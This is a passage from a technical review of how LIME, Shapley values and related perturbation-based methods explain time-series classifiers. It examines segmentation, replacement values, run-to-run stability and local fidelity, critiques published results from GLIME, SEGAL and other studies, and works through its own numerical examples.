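The clearest exception was ResNet on the star data, where three of the algorithms (binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation) produced a mixture of very long and very short segments. They did worse than the others when the explanation method replaced segments with zeros and the test replaced readings with Gaussian noise, but better when the test used the overall mean, especially if the explanation method had used the average training series. The best segmentation algorithm therefore depended on the replacement values in both the explanation method and the test.

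MiniRocket on GunPoint was another exception. Explanations that used the average training series scored better on AUC Difference, while those that used zeros scored better on InterpretTime. Papadeas and colleagues found that, with the explanations based on the average series, accuracy fell and then rose again as InterpretTime corrupted more of each series. Accuracy should not recover as a classifier loses more of its evidence. They suspect it did because they had left out the noise training that InterpretTime relies on, which had made the non-neural classifiers less accurate.

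For MiniRocket on MilitaryPress, zeros scored better under two of InterpretTime's four kinds of replacement, while the average series scored better under the other two and under AUC Difference. Overall, Papadeas and colleagues found zeros and averages about equally good and lean towards the average where the two differ substantially. In preliminary tests, using several random training series instead was slightly better, but the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of series.

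Their most practical result is a correction for length. Both tests need a score for every reading, and the obvious conversion copies each segment's score to all its readings. Suppose a segment of 60 readings scores 0.36 and one of 10 readings scores 0.30. Copying the scores puts all 60 readings of the long segment first, so a test that removes ten readings at a time begins with a sixth of that segment. Dividing each score by the segment's length,

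$$r_i = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|} \quad \text{for each reading } i \text{ in segment } S,$$

gives 0.006 and 0.030 per reading, and the test now begins with the short segment. The readings' scores also add up to the segment's score again. The correction improved results in the vast majority of cases, most of all with uneven cuts, and changed practically nothing for equal ones. It repairs the conversion for the test, and a reader who wants to know which whole segment matters most should still choose the one with 0.36.

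Elaborate cuts probably gain little for LIME, as they did for Shapley values, since both methods remove combinations of the same segments and gave nearly the same scores in the three-segment heartbeat. The nearest direct evidence for LIME is from TS-MULE's forecasting tests, where equal windows did well on short inputs and cuts based on the matrix profile did better on longer ones. However, uneven segments can also affect LIME through its regression weights. If the distance between a copy and the original depends on the readings, as in LIMESegment, a copy missing a long segment tends to get a small weight, whereas Shapley weights depend only on how many segments are missing.

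### A pattern with a boundary through it

An average over many series can hide the effect of a segment boundary that cuts through the pattern the classifier detects. Suppose a classifier outputs a probability of 0.10, plus 0.50 if the series contains a complete pulse and 0.30 if another stretch, C, is present. The table shows the scores for the pulse when it lies in one, two or four segments. The LIME scores assume equal weights and no ridge penalty.

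| Pieces of the pulse | LIME: each piece | LIME: total | Shapley: each piece | Shapley: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

C scores 0.30 throughout. With one boundary through the pulse, both methods therefore rank C first, although removing C lowers the output by only 0.30 and removing either half of the pulse lowers it by 0.50. With four pieces, adding up the Shapley values of neighbouring pieces still recovers the pulse's importance. The LIME scores add up to only 0.25, less than C's score, because a random mask keeps all four pieces only one time in sixteen. Fine cuts can therefore harm LIME more than the Shapley study suggests. Giving more weight to copies that resemble the original series reduces the loss.

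The ranking of the segments can also be arbitrary. *Sparseness optimized feature importance for time series classification* (2026) contains a proof that the best ranking is unique under a modularity assumption, roughly that segments contribute independently. Without that assumption, several rankings can be equally good. The two halves of the pulse, for example, can be ranked in either order.

One remedy is to cut around known patterns. Menadjiev and colleagues do this with the named waves of a heartbeat, but few datasets have named patterns like these. *ShapeX* (2025) instead learns a set of shapelets from training data. For each new series, it measures how strongly every shapelet matches at each time step and uses the matches to derive one segment per shapelet, which should keep each learned pattern whole. It then scores the segments with Shapley values and, to save time, considers only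 combinations of segments connected to the one it is scoring. But if the classifier relies on a pattern that the shapelets missed, the explanation has no segment for it.

A check that takes less computation and works with any method is to shift all the boundaries by half a segment and run the explanation again. If the top-ranked region moves, the first result probably depended partly on where the boundaries were.

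### When the difference is in the frequency

Some evidence runs through the whole series, so it has no boundaries to find. Suppose a faulty motor hums at twice the frequency of a healthy one throughout the recording. Any quarter of the recording is enough to recognise the fault, so the classifier gives 0.90 unless all four quarters are missing, in which case it gives 0.10. LIME with equal weights scores each quarter 0.10. These equal scores correctly show that no quarter matters more than the others, but they don't show that the classifier relies on pitch, and moving the boundaries wouldn't change that.

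*Time is Not Enough* proposes removing frequencies instead. Its framework, SpectralX, applies a short-time Fourier transform with a window of 16 readings that moves 8 readings at a time. This turns the series into a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. SpectralX removes combinations of cells, converts each altered grid back into a series and runs the classifier on it. LIME and other methods can then score cells as they score segments.

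The paper also introduces its own scoring method. One part removes cells from the original, and the other adds cells to the background signal that LIMESegment uses as a replacement. The combined score weights removal at 0.8 and insertion at 0.2. The experiments covered nine UCR datasets and three networks. The faithfulness scores below are for the top feature, and the robustness scores are for the top eight.

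| Method | Faithfulness: time | Faithfulness: time and frequency | Robustness: time | Robustness: time and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LIMESegment | 0.148 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Combined method | 0.147 | 0.154 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The differences in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between networks (standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.08), but they are fairly consistent. The combined method did better with frequencies on eight of the nine datasets, by 0.001 to 0.015. The time-domain versions also had an advantage, because they blanked out 16 whole readings while the frequency versions removed only one band of frequencies. The frequency versions matched them with a smaller change, which counts in favour of using frequencies.

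The more impressive-looking robustness gains could be due entirely to the noise, which differed between the two columns. The paper suggests that noise affects the raw series more than the frequencies.

Using a grid still requires choosing the size of its cells. A longer window makes each cell longer in time and narrower in frequency. On CinCECGTorso, the dataset with the longest series, removing LIME's top cell lowered the probability by 0.043 with a window of 16 readings, 0.064 with 64 and 0.155 with 128. On the same dataset, switching from time segments to the grid with the shortest window changed the result by only 0.003.

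The paper's synthetic experiment compares scoring methods within the grid and leaves out time segments, so it doesn't measure how much they would have missed. The problem seems ideal for that test. One class has a slow wave in its first 16 readings and a fast one in its last 16, and another has them the other way round, so the same stretches matter for both classes and only the frequencies differ. For the top eight cells, the combined method's agreement with the reference ranking was 0.580 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.545 for LIME, with standard deviations of about 0.1. The printed formula cannot exceed 0.57 at that depth, so the published scores must involve some rescaling. The reference ranks cells by signal strength, which may differ from their importance to the classifier.

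Twenty graduate students ranked explanations from four scoring methods, and the combined method came first in 46.6% of cases. All four explanations used the frequency grid, so the result doesn't show whether people prefer frequencies to segments.

### Explanations built from rises and peaks

Even a well-placed segment doesn't show which of its features mattered. In *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio fit LIME's linear model to events rather than segments. They still replace random stretches with zeros or a mean and weight the altered copies by dynamic time warping. They then list the events in every copy, describing each rise or fall by its start time, duration and average slope, and each peak or trough by its time and height. A clustering algorithm groups similar events, so one group might contain steep rises near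 the start. They count how many events each copy has in each group, and a ridge regression predicts the classifier's output from those counts.

Each coefficient now belongs to an event a person can describe, such as an early peak. The method, later named LOMATCE, also avoids fixed boundaries in the explanation, but the blanked-out stretches still have edges. Replacing part of a slope with zeros can create a sudden fall at one end and a sudden rise at the other, which the algorithm may count as events. The regression can then give weight to events the original series never contained.

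In tests on a convolutional network, replacing removed segments with zeros gave the regression higher local fidelity than replacing them with the mean. The scores were 0.76 and 0.67 on ECG200, and 0.64 and 0.44 on GunPoint. Mekonnen and colleagues think zeros may preserve the explanation better. Zeros may instead cause larger, simpler changes that a linear model can fit more easily, whether or not those changes resemble the loss of real evidence. The scores are averages over 100 series per dataset, but the 15% of ECG200 used for testing is only 30 heartbeats, so the 100 must include repeats or come from several random splits.

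In *LOMATCE*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2025) extended the comparison to three established explanation methods and reported that their own method was better at finding the relevant time steps on some of the datasets.

### What it means for a segment to be absent

Each replacement answers a different question about the segment, and each can smuggle in information about the class.

| Replacement | What "absent" means | When the replacement itself points to a class |
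|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The signal is flat at zero | Zero is a typical reading for one class |
| Mean of the segment | The shape is gone but the level remains | The level separates the classes |
| Noise | The values are ordinary but their order is random | One class is noisier than the other |
| Piece of another series | Something from a different case is there | The borrowed piece shows its own class |
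| Warped or scaled copy | The same shape has another speed or size | Speed or size separates the classes |
| Generated signal | A model guesses the segment from the rest | The rest already reveals the class |

Zeros are fairly neutral in a z-normalised heartbeat, but in raw electricity data they mean the appliance is off. A classifier that separates a fridge from a kettle may have learned that long stretches of zero suggest a kettle, in which case replacing any segment with zeros adds evidence for "kettle".

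Replacing a segment with its own mean can leave the evidence in place. If ischaemia raises the whole stretch after the main spike, replacing the readings 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 with 1.2 preserves the rise, so the segment scores close to zero.

The average training series looks more realistic, but it is closer to the more common class. If some reading in ECG200 is usually 0 in the 133 normal beats and 1 in the 67 ischaemic ones, the overall average is 0.335, which is closer to the normal value. Putting that average into an ischaemic beat removes most of the evidence, while putting it into a normal beat changes little. Averaging each class separately and taking the midpoint would avoid this imbalance.

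Filling a removed segment with data from the opposite class adds class information on purpose. For an ischaemic heartbeat, the scores then show which parts make it ischaemic rather than normal, which is often what a doctor wants to know. They don't show every part the classifier uses, because features that both classes share will score zero.

Abanda, Mori and Lozano, in *Ad-hoc explanation for time series classification*, depart furthest from removing segments. They alter the series by warping, scaling, adding noise or slicing, because an action's speed or size may determine its class. If slowing down a gesture changes the prediction but shrinking it doesn't, the classifier evidently depends on speed, which blanking out segments would not have shown. A low score for warping doesn't mean the gesture is unimportant, though, since the classifier may recognise it at any speed.

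The choice of replacement can affect scores more than the choice of explanation method. *TIMING* (2025) compared integrated gradients with several variants. Integrated gradients scored 0.172 when averages replaced the removed readings and 0.342 when zeros did, while the best variant scored 0.177 and 0.366. Using zeros instead of averages roughly doubled every score, but the best and worst methods differed by at most about 7%.

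### Two cuts and five replacements on an aircraft engine

Ideally, a study would vary the cuts and the replacements together. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, set out to do this with a network that predicts how long it will be until a simulated aircraft engine fails. This is a regression task, so the explanations are for a predicted lifetime rather than a class. Each of the 256 test inputs has 20 channels of 160 readings.

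One method cut the series into equal windows, and the other chose boundaries to minimise the squared distance between each reading and the mean of its segment. The replacements were zeros, ones, the segment's mean and two kinds of noise. Using the second method with the segment's mean makes segments as flat as possible and then replaces them with a flat line, so removal would often change very little. The published results are split only by replacement, so they don't show whether this happened.

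The results for LIME are below. Identity is the share of cases in which the same input gets the same explanation twice. Stability is the correlation between the distance between inputs and the distance between their explanations. Selectivity measures how quickly the prediction error grows as the most important readings are removed.

| Replacement in LIME | Identity | Stability | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
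| Zeros | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.835 |
| Ones | 1.000 | 0.349 | 0.728 |
| Segment's mean | 0.004 | 0.130 | 0.573 |
| Normal noise | 0.008 | 0.131 | 0.582 |
| Uniform noise | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.560 |

Zeros do much better on all three measures, except that ones tie with them on identity. Shapley values show the same pattern. Grad-CAM, which computes importance from a network's internal layers, was the best method overall, but LIME with zeros beat it on selectivity, 0.835 to 0.741.

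There are reasons to be careful about these results. Solís-Martín and colleagues had standardised every channel, so zero is the channel's average and one is a standard deviation above it. The good results for zeros are therefore evidence for using the channel's average. The selectivity test also appears to remove readings by setting them to zero, which would favour explanations that did the same. The identity score for the segment's mean is puzzling too. Fresh noise can change an explanation between runs, but the mean of a fixed segment is as constant as zero, so something else, perhaps the random masks, must have differed.

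### Generated replacements and the smallest critical set

Sivill and Flach tried to avoid out-of-distribution inputs in LIMESegment by replacing removed segments with a background signal. In *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* (2023), Meng, Wagner and Triguero instead train a neural network to generate the replacement.

During training, they hide random stretches of real series and the network fills them in from what remains. A second network tries to tell the results from real series, which pushes the first towards realistic ones. To explain a prediction, they generate several versions of the missing part $r$ and average the classifier's outputs:

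$$f(x \text{ without } r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})} \big[ f(\tilde{x}_r, x_{\setminus r}) \big].$$

Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the part of the series that remains. The generator samples a plausible $\tilde{x}_r$ given that part.

Meng and colleagues tested this by replacing a random 20% or 50% of the readings and measuring the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was usually higher with generated values than with zeros or noise. The exception was InsectWingbeat, where about 57% of the readings are missing. They had filled those gaps with zeros, so the classifier had been trained on data with many zeros.

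However, accuracy may also be higher because the generator is putting the evidence back. In the three-segment heartbeat, removing B lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30. If the remaining segments look ischaemic, a good generator might restore an ischaemic B four times in five. The average output would then be $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.78$, a fall of 0.12 instead of 0.60. The 0.12 correctly measures what B adds to what the other segments already imply, but it greatly understates how much the classifier relies on B. The accuracy test can't distinguish realism from restored evidence, because both raise accuracy.

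Meng and colleagues combine the generator with a search for the smallest set of readings whose replacement changes the predicted class. The search starts with a few long segments and looks for a small group that is enough to change the class. It then splits that group into shorter segments and searches again, until the segments are single readings. Because it tests segments in groups, it can find duplicated evidence that one-at-a-time removal would miss. A penalty for gaps favours connected stretches. On images of handwritten digits, treated as series, starting from long segments reduced the average size of the set found from 69 readings to 38 and the time from about 100 seconds to 20.

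They compared methods by how many readings they had to replace, in order of importance, before the class changed. Their method, with a genetic algorithm as the search, needed no more replacements than integrated gradients, plain gradients or either of two versions of LIME on any of the 20 problems in their results. On NATOPS, a gesture dataset, it needed 128, compared with 822.5 for LIME. But this count is exactly what their search minimises, and the comparison used their own generator. Their version of LIME also had to score all 1,224 readings of each NATOPS series separately, so its result is a poor guide to how LIME would do with ten segments.

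Comparing the two versions of LIME is more informative about replacements, because they differ only in whether they use zeros or generated values. Generated values gave the smaller set on only 11 of the 20 problems, even though the test used the same generator. More realistic altered series did not reliably lead to better explanations. In supplementary tests, Meng and colleagues likewise found that how well a generator filled gaps did not significantly affect the final results.

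The smallest set of segments whose replacement changes the predicted class can leave out evidence the classifier uses. If the classifier needs both halves of a pulse, replacing one half is enough to change the class, so the search will usually return only that half. The search has to return both halves if either one alone is enough for the classifier.

The highlighted parts can also vary from run to run. Repeated searches on one pen stroke from a dataset with 20 classes highlighted different parts, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the 19 other classes that the prediction could change to. When they specified in advance which class it should change to, the highlighted parts became much more consistent.

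## Why LIME's scores vary between runs and lose local fidelity

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same heartbeat can give different scores even with the same classifier and cuts. Run-to-run stability is how closely repeated runs agree. Unlike robustness, it involves no change to the series.

The usual measure is the Jaccard index. It takes the top few segments from each of two runs, $A$ and $B$, and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either:

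$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If each run picks three segments and they have two in common, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate model reproduces the classifier's output near the series. One can measure it with the same weighted error that LIME minimises when it fits the surrogate:

$$E = \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)}.$$

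An error of zero means the surrogate matches the classifier on every copy with nonzero weight. Papers more often report the weighted R², which is 1 minus the ratio of $E$ to the weighted variance of the classifier's outputs.

### Stable without fitting, fitting without being stable

An explanation can be stable and still fit the classifier badly. For the earlier classifier that needs both A and B, if LIME uses each of the eight masks once with equal weights, it returns the same scores every time. But the surrogate is off by 0.20 on every copy, so the error $E$ is 0.04. For instance, it predicts 0.70 for the full heartbeat, where the classifier gives 0.90.

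The opposite can happen when two segments are nearly tied. Suppose a classifier's output is almost exactly 0.20, plus 0.30 if segment A is present and 0.30 if segment B is. One run might score A at 0.31 and B at 0.29, and the next might reverse them. Both surrogates are off by 0.01, and only on copies that keep just one of the two segments, so R² is above 0.99. But a reader looking for the top segment would see A after one run and B after the other.

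There is still a connection between the two properties. With equal weights, no ridge penalty and $n$ random masks, the sampling error in a score is roughly

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s = \sqrt{E}$ is the typical gap between the surrogate and the classifier. For the classifier that needs both segments, $s$ is 0.20, so 100 masks give a sampling error of 0.04. For the nearly additive heartbeat in the earlier worked example, $s$ is 0.0125 and the error is 0.0025, which is easily small enough to tell A's score of 0.1125 from C's 0.0625. A surrogate that fitted every copy exactly would give the same scores in every run, as long as the masks varied enough to determine them.

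This estimate assumes that all the copies count equally. In standard LIME they often don't.

### When almost no copy carries any weight

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability to the combination of its weights and its ridge penalty. Their argument is about photographs, where the units are patches of pixels, but it applies to any list of units. They use the weight

$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

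where $m$ is the number of units that the mask removes. LIME's default for images is $\sigma = 0.25$.

LIME draws masks uniformly, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each segment. With 20 segments, a typical mask therefore removes about 10, and its copy gets a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{10}{0.25^2}\right) = e^{-160} \approx 3 \times 10^{-70}.$$

Even a copy with one segment removed gets a weight of only $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. Such copies are also rare, since only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible masks remove one segment or none. A run with 1,000 masks has about a 2% chance of drawing any of those 21. In the other 98% of runs, the weights of all 1,000 copies add up to less than $2 \times 10^{-11}$.

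The regression that fits the surrogate minimizes the weighted error plus a ridge penalty, and the penalty does not shrink with the weights. When the weights are this small, any sizeable score increases the penalty far more than it reduces the weighted error, so the regression shrinks all the scores almost to zero. The surrogate is then nearly constant and explains almost none of the variation in the classifier's output.

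The order of the scores can change too, as a smaller example shows. Take nine segments, as in the heartbeat study by Neves and colleagues, with 1,000 masks, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$. Assume that the copies include the unaltered series at least once. That copy fixes the surrogate's output for the full series, and copies that have lost two or more segments have negligible weights. The score of segment $k$ then comes almost entirely from copies in which it alone is missing:

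$$\beta_k \approx n_k\, \Delta_k\, e^{-16}.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the fall in probability when segment $k$ is removed, and $n_k$ is the number of random masks that remove only that segment.

With 512 possible masks, $n_k$ averages about two but varies a lot. Suppose removing one segment lowers the probability by 0.60 and removing another lowers it by 0.40. If the masks isolate the more important segment once and the other three times, the less important segment gets twice the score. By this formula, the less important segment scores higher in about a third of runs. Software that scales its colours to the largest score would hide that both scores are around $10^{-7}$.

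More masks help, because the counts even out, but they help slowly. Tan and colleagues derive a number of masks that is enough to bring LIME's scores within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their long-run values with probability $1 - \delta$. Up to a constant factor, their proof gives

$$n_{\text{LIME}} = \varepsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log\frac{4d}{\delta}.$$

The theorem in the main text of the paper has a much larger expression, with $d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2}$ in place of the middle terms, but the proof only needs the smaller one. For their own way of drawing masks, which they call GLIME-Binomial, they get

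$$n_{\text{GLIME}} = \varepsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log\frac{4d}{\delta}.$$

The difference is the factor $2^{4d}$, which is about $10^{24}$ for 20 segments.

Both formulas give a sufficient number of masks, and the number actually needed may be far lower, so they don't prove that LIME needs $10^{24}$ times as many masks. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, yet GLIME-Binomial was stable with a few hundred masks in the experiments. The bounds are even less informative for LIMESegment's three segments, for which only eight masks exist.

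The experiments give better support for the diagnosis. Tan and colleagues explained two image networks' predictions on 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds for each. At $\sigma = 0.25$, LIME's top 20 patches from different seeds had a Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. Giving every copy the same weight made LIME noticeably more stable at small values of $\sigma$. Dropping the ridge penalty helped only a little, because too few copies still had enough weight to determine the scores. At $\sigma = 1$ and above, neither change made much difference.

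The weights therefore depend heavily on how the software measures distance. Tan and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between masks, whose square is the number of removed patches. If the distance is instead the share of segments removed, a copy that has lost 10 of 20 segments gets a weight of $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ at the same $\sigma$, which is still small but far larger than the $10^{-70}$ that the Euclidean distance gives.

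Tran and colleagues argue that LEFTIST and the method by Neves and colleagues inherit LIME's instability because they use its standard weights, while LIMESegment avoids it by using dynamic time warping. Neither claim follows unless the kernel width is known. Warping distances are in the units of the readings, and a kernel that is narrow compared with them would again give the copies negligible weights. Having only three segments probably protects LIMESegment more than warping does, since half of its eight masks remove at most one segment. Warping distances also don't guarantee stability, since Richards' smartwatch explanations came from an extended LIMESegment and never stayed the same under tiny noise.

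### Drawing masks close to the original

The remedy in GLIME-Binomial is to stop drawing copies that the weights will then discard. It keeps each segment independently with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives every copy a weight of 1. Masks now turn up in proportion to the weights that LIME would have given them. Tan and colleagues prove that with unlimited masks the two methods give the same scores, so GLIME-Binomial changes how quickly LIME gets to its answer and leaves the answer itself alone.

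The table gives an example with 20 segments. The first three columns of results are calculated from the formulas, and the last is the Jaccard index that Tan and colleagues report for ImageNet photographs with 1,024 copies.

| $\sigma$ | LIME: weight with 1 segment removed | LIME: weight with 10 removed | GLIME-Binomial: average number removed | GLIME-Binomial: Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
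| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.000002 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.36 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 5.4 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 9.8 | 0.661 |

The nearly perfect stability in the top row is suspicious. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula keeps each segment with a probability of 0.9999999, so 1,000 masks would almost always produce 1,000 copies of the unaltered input. A regression on identical copies cannot estimate any segment's effect, so it returns the same empty explanation in every run and scores high on the Jaccard index. The published index is not quite 1, so the software may not have followed the printed formula exactly. Still, stability is highest where the masks remove the least, so a user who chose $\sigma$ for stability alone would tend to pick the setting that reveals the least about the classifier.

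A variant called GLIME-Gauss is more convincing on this point. It adds normally distributed noise to the input instead of removing anything, and its regression uses the noise values as inputs rather than ones and zeros. Its index with 1,024 copies was about 0.91 at all four values of $\sigma$. Because the noise always changes the input, the method's stability can't come from copies that are all alike.

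Both variants also fitted better than LIME. With 2,048 copies, LIME's R² was close to zero at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $0.5$, and generally lower than GLIME's at the other widths. However, LIME's software computes R² on the same copies it used for the fit. Copies close to the original are easier for a linear formula to fit, because most classifiers are nearly linear over a small enough region. A higher R² may therefore mean that the method used copies that were easier to fit.

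Tan and colleagues also object that LIME's copies are too far from the original to be called local, whatever their weights. On ImageNet, the typical distance from a copy to the original was about 0.7 times the length of the original (the square root of its summed squares). The distance must be about the same for a z-normalised heartbeat with zeros as replacements, because removing half the segments removes about half of the summed squares on average, and the square root of a half is 0.71. The copies also lie on one side of the original, because masking only moves a reading towards its replacement, so the choice of replacement changes the explanation. Tan and colleagues compared six replacements, including black, white and the average colour of the patch. The single most important patch had a Jaccard index below 0.7 across replacements, even with more than 2,000 masks.

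GLIME-Gauss avoids this because it needs no replacement, but it measures something different. Without the ridge penalty, its scores approach the classifier's average gradient around the input, which is what an older attribution method, SmoothGrad, computes. If a heartbeat is so clearly ischaemic that small noise leaves the probability at 0.99, this average is close to zero everywhere, even if removing the stretch after the main spike would lower the probability to 0.20. Finding out what the classifier would do without a segment requires removing the whole segment, which takes the input outside the immediate neighbourhood of the original. Poor fidelity to small changes is therefore a defect only if the explanation is meant to describe the effects of small changes.

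None of these experiments used time series. Besides the photographs, Tan and colleagues tested GLIME-Binomial on 100 film reviews, where it was again more stable than LIME. They also ran two tests, with ten participants in each, in which people rated explanations of photographs. When the network was right, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and GLIME scored 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. When the network was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them see why, and GLIME scored 3.42 and LIME 2.33. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed to participants, who had no way to check them against the network.

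### Pedestrian counts in Chinatown

Tran and colleagues looked for similar problems in Chinatown, a real time-series dataset from the UCR archive that contains pedestrian counts at different times of day, divided into two classes. They plotted the test series, one chosen series and its LIME copies in two dimensions, and drew three conclusions.

They first point out that some copies lie far from the series they are meant to explain. This is almost certainly correct, since removing whole segments would have that effect. The plot adds little support, because reducing a series to two dimensions discards the distance in all the others, and because the distances depend on what replaces the removed segments.

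Their next observation is that all the copies around the chosen series belong to a single class. They argue that this forces every segment's score to zero. That would be true if the surrogate were fitted to class labels, since a regression on nothing but ones has no differences to explain. It is not true in general of a surrogate fitted to probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives

$$f = 0.60 + 0.05\,z_A + 0.25\,z_B + 0.03\,z_C.$$

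The classifier's output ranges from 0.60 to 0.93, so it assigns every copy to the same class, but LIME without a penalty still recovers the scores 0.05, 0.25 and 0.03 exactly. The scores fall to almost zero only if the probabilities barely change, as when a confident network gives every copy a probability between 0.998 and 0.999.

Tran and colleagues blame class imbalance in the dataset, because copies are likely to fall in the larger class. But imbalance can only be an indirect cause, because the class of a copy depends on the classifier and the replacement values. Even a classifier trained on balanced data could assign every copy to one class if the replacements resembled that class. Baer and colleagues' class-dependent results suggest that this problem is common. Zero scores might even be accurate. If a classifier predicts class 1 whenever a series lacks evidence for the other class, removing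 segments from a class 1 series changes nothing, and no segment is responsible for the prediction. Replacing segments with pieces from the other class would better show what the classifier responds to.

Tran and colleagues show that 100 LIMESegment copies of a Chinatown series contain many duplicates. Three segments allow only eight distinct copies, however many LIMESegment draws. The main limitation is that LIMESegment has only one background signal for each series, so its replacements lack variety.

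The duplicates cause a small amount of instability because random drawing gives some masks more copies than others. For the classifier that needs both A and B, 100 random masks leave a sampling error of about 0.04 in each score, enough to rank A first in one run and B first in the next. Running the classifier once on each of the eight masks would remove this error and take 92 fewer runs.

Using every mask once is also possible with more than three segments. Nine segments have 512 masks and ten have 1,024. Neves and colleagues and LEFTIST both draw 1,000 masks at random, which with ten segments would cover only about 640 of the 1,024. For roughly the same computation, LEFTIST could use every mask once, and all runs would then agree if the replacement were fixed, as with its default straight line. The narrow-kernel problem would also become less serious, because each segment would be missing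 on its own exactly once, so the tiny scores would at least rank the segments in the same order as the falls $\Delta_k$. LIME needs random masks only when there are too many segments to try every combination.

### Generated copies and tuned weights

SEGAL is a version of LIME for series with several channels. It masks and scores single readings instead of segments, which makes random masks unavoidable. Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2024), in *SEGAL time series classification*, argue that LIME is unstable on time series because the altered copies are out-of-distribution and the kernel width is hard to set. The details and results below come from a chapter on SEGAL in Meng's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models* (2024).

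The argument is that a classifier has learned nothing about out-of-distribution copies, so its output may vary erratically from one copy to the next. A linear model fitted to such outputs depends heavily on which copies were sampled. On realistic copies, a good classifier's output should change smoothly, so different random samples should lead to similar fits.

SEGAL changes three parts of LIME:

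- For each copy, it draws a number between 0.5 and 1 and keeps each reading with that probability. Copies therefore keep 75% of their readings on average, compared with 50% in standard LIME.
- A neural network that has learned to fill gaps in the training series supplies the missing values.
- The weights depend on the order of the distances instead of their size. If $N$ copies are ranked from the nearest, which has rank 0, to the furthest, the copy with rank $k$ gets the weight

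$$w_k = \exp\!\left(-\alpha \frac{k}{N}\right).$$

The nearest copy always has a weight of 1, so the weights can't all be close to zero, as they are with a narrow kernel. A suitable $\alpha$ also depends less on the scale of the data than a suitable $\sigma$ does. SEGAL measures distance with dynamic time warping and searches for the $\alpha$ that gives the most stable explanations.

The copies did end up closer to the original. On JapaneseVowels, their average distance from it (based on cosine similarity) was 0.241 for standard LIME, 0.051 with generated values, and 0.018 when SEGAL also kept more of the readings.

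Meng tested stability on 14 time-series datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images whose 28 rows of pixels served as time steps. The classifiers were a Transformer and an LSTM. Each explanation used 10,000 copies, and the Jaccard index measured how much the top 1% of readings overlapped across 20 runs. Several intermediate versions show the effect of each change. The table averages the published results for each dataset over all 15 datasets.

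| Version | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with default settings | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| $\sigma$ tuned for stability (OptiLIME) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Tuned $\sigma$, more readings kept | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Tuned $\sigma$, more readings kept, generated values | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SEGAL (as above, with rank-based weights) | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement over LIME came from tuning the kernel width, which supports the claim about badly set weights and agrees with the finding on photographs that stability depends strongly on $\sigma$. Keeping more of the readings made almost no difference on its own. The rank-based weights did not make explanations significantly more stable either, but on most datasets they reduced the number of steps needed to find a good setting.

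Two other modified versions of LIME were no more stable than the default. BayesLIME, which chooses its masks more selectively, averaged 0.54 and 0.66, the same as standard LIME. Slime keeps adding copies, up to a limit of 20,000, until a statistical test suggests that the top readings have settled. It was the least stable of all, at 0.42 and 0.50, possibly because it starts with only 500 copies and passed the test too soon.

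Generated values raised the average index by 0.07 for the Transformer and 0.05 for the LSTM. These gains were only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 and 0.041). The largest gain was on MNIST, which consists of images, where the Transformer's index rose from 0.49 to 0.85. The Transformer's index fell from 0.43 to 0.30 on ArticularyWordRecognition and from 0.43 to 0.38 on NATOPS.

The results also fit the out-of-distribution explanation less well than they should if it were the main cause. The generator's error on ArticularyWordRecognition was the fourth lowest of the 15 datasets, though Meng suggests that it may not have been good enough there, and its error on NATOPS was lower still. On these two datasets the generator may instead have filled the gaps so accurately that it restored the evidence, leaving the regression little to detect. Meng also expects unstable explanations for classifiers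 that generalise poorly, since their output should be jagged. Yet SEGAL's explanations had an index of 0.95 for the Handwriting LSTM, which classified only 7% of the test series correctly.

The number of readings per series is a much better guide to stability. With both classifiers, SEGAL's four lowest scores were on the four datasets with more than 900 readings per series, where the index was between 0.27 and 0.62. On every other dataset it was above 0.73. A regression that estimates 1,296 scores from 10,000 copies has far fewer copies per score than one that estimates 90 scores. Realistic replacements may help, but estimating fewer scores, as segments allow, probably helps more.

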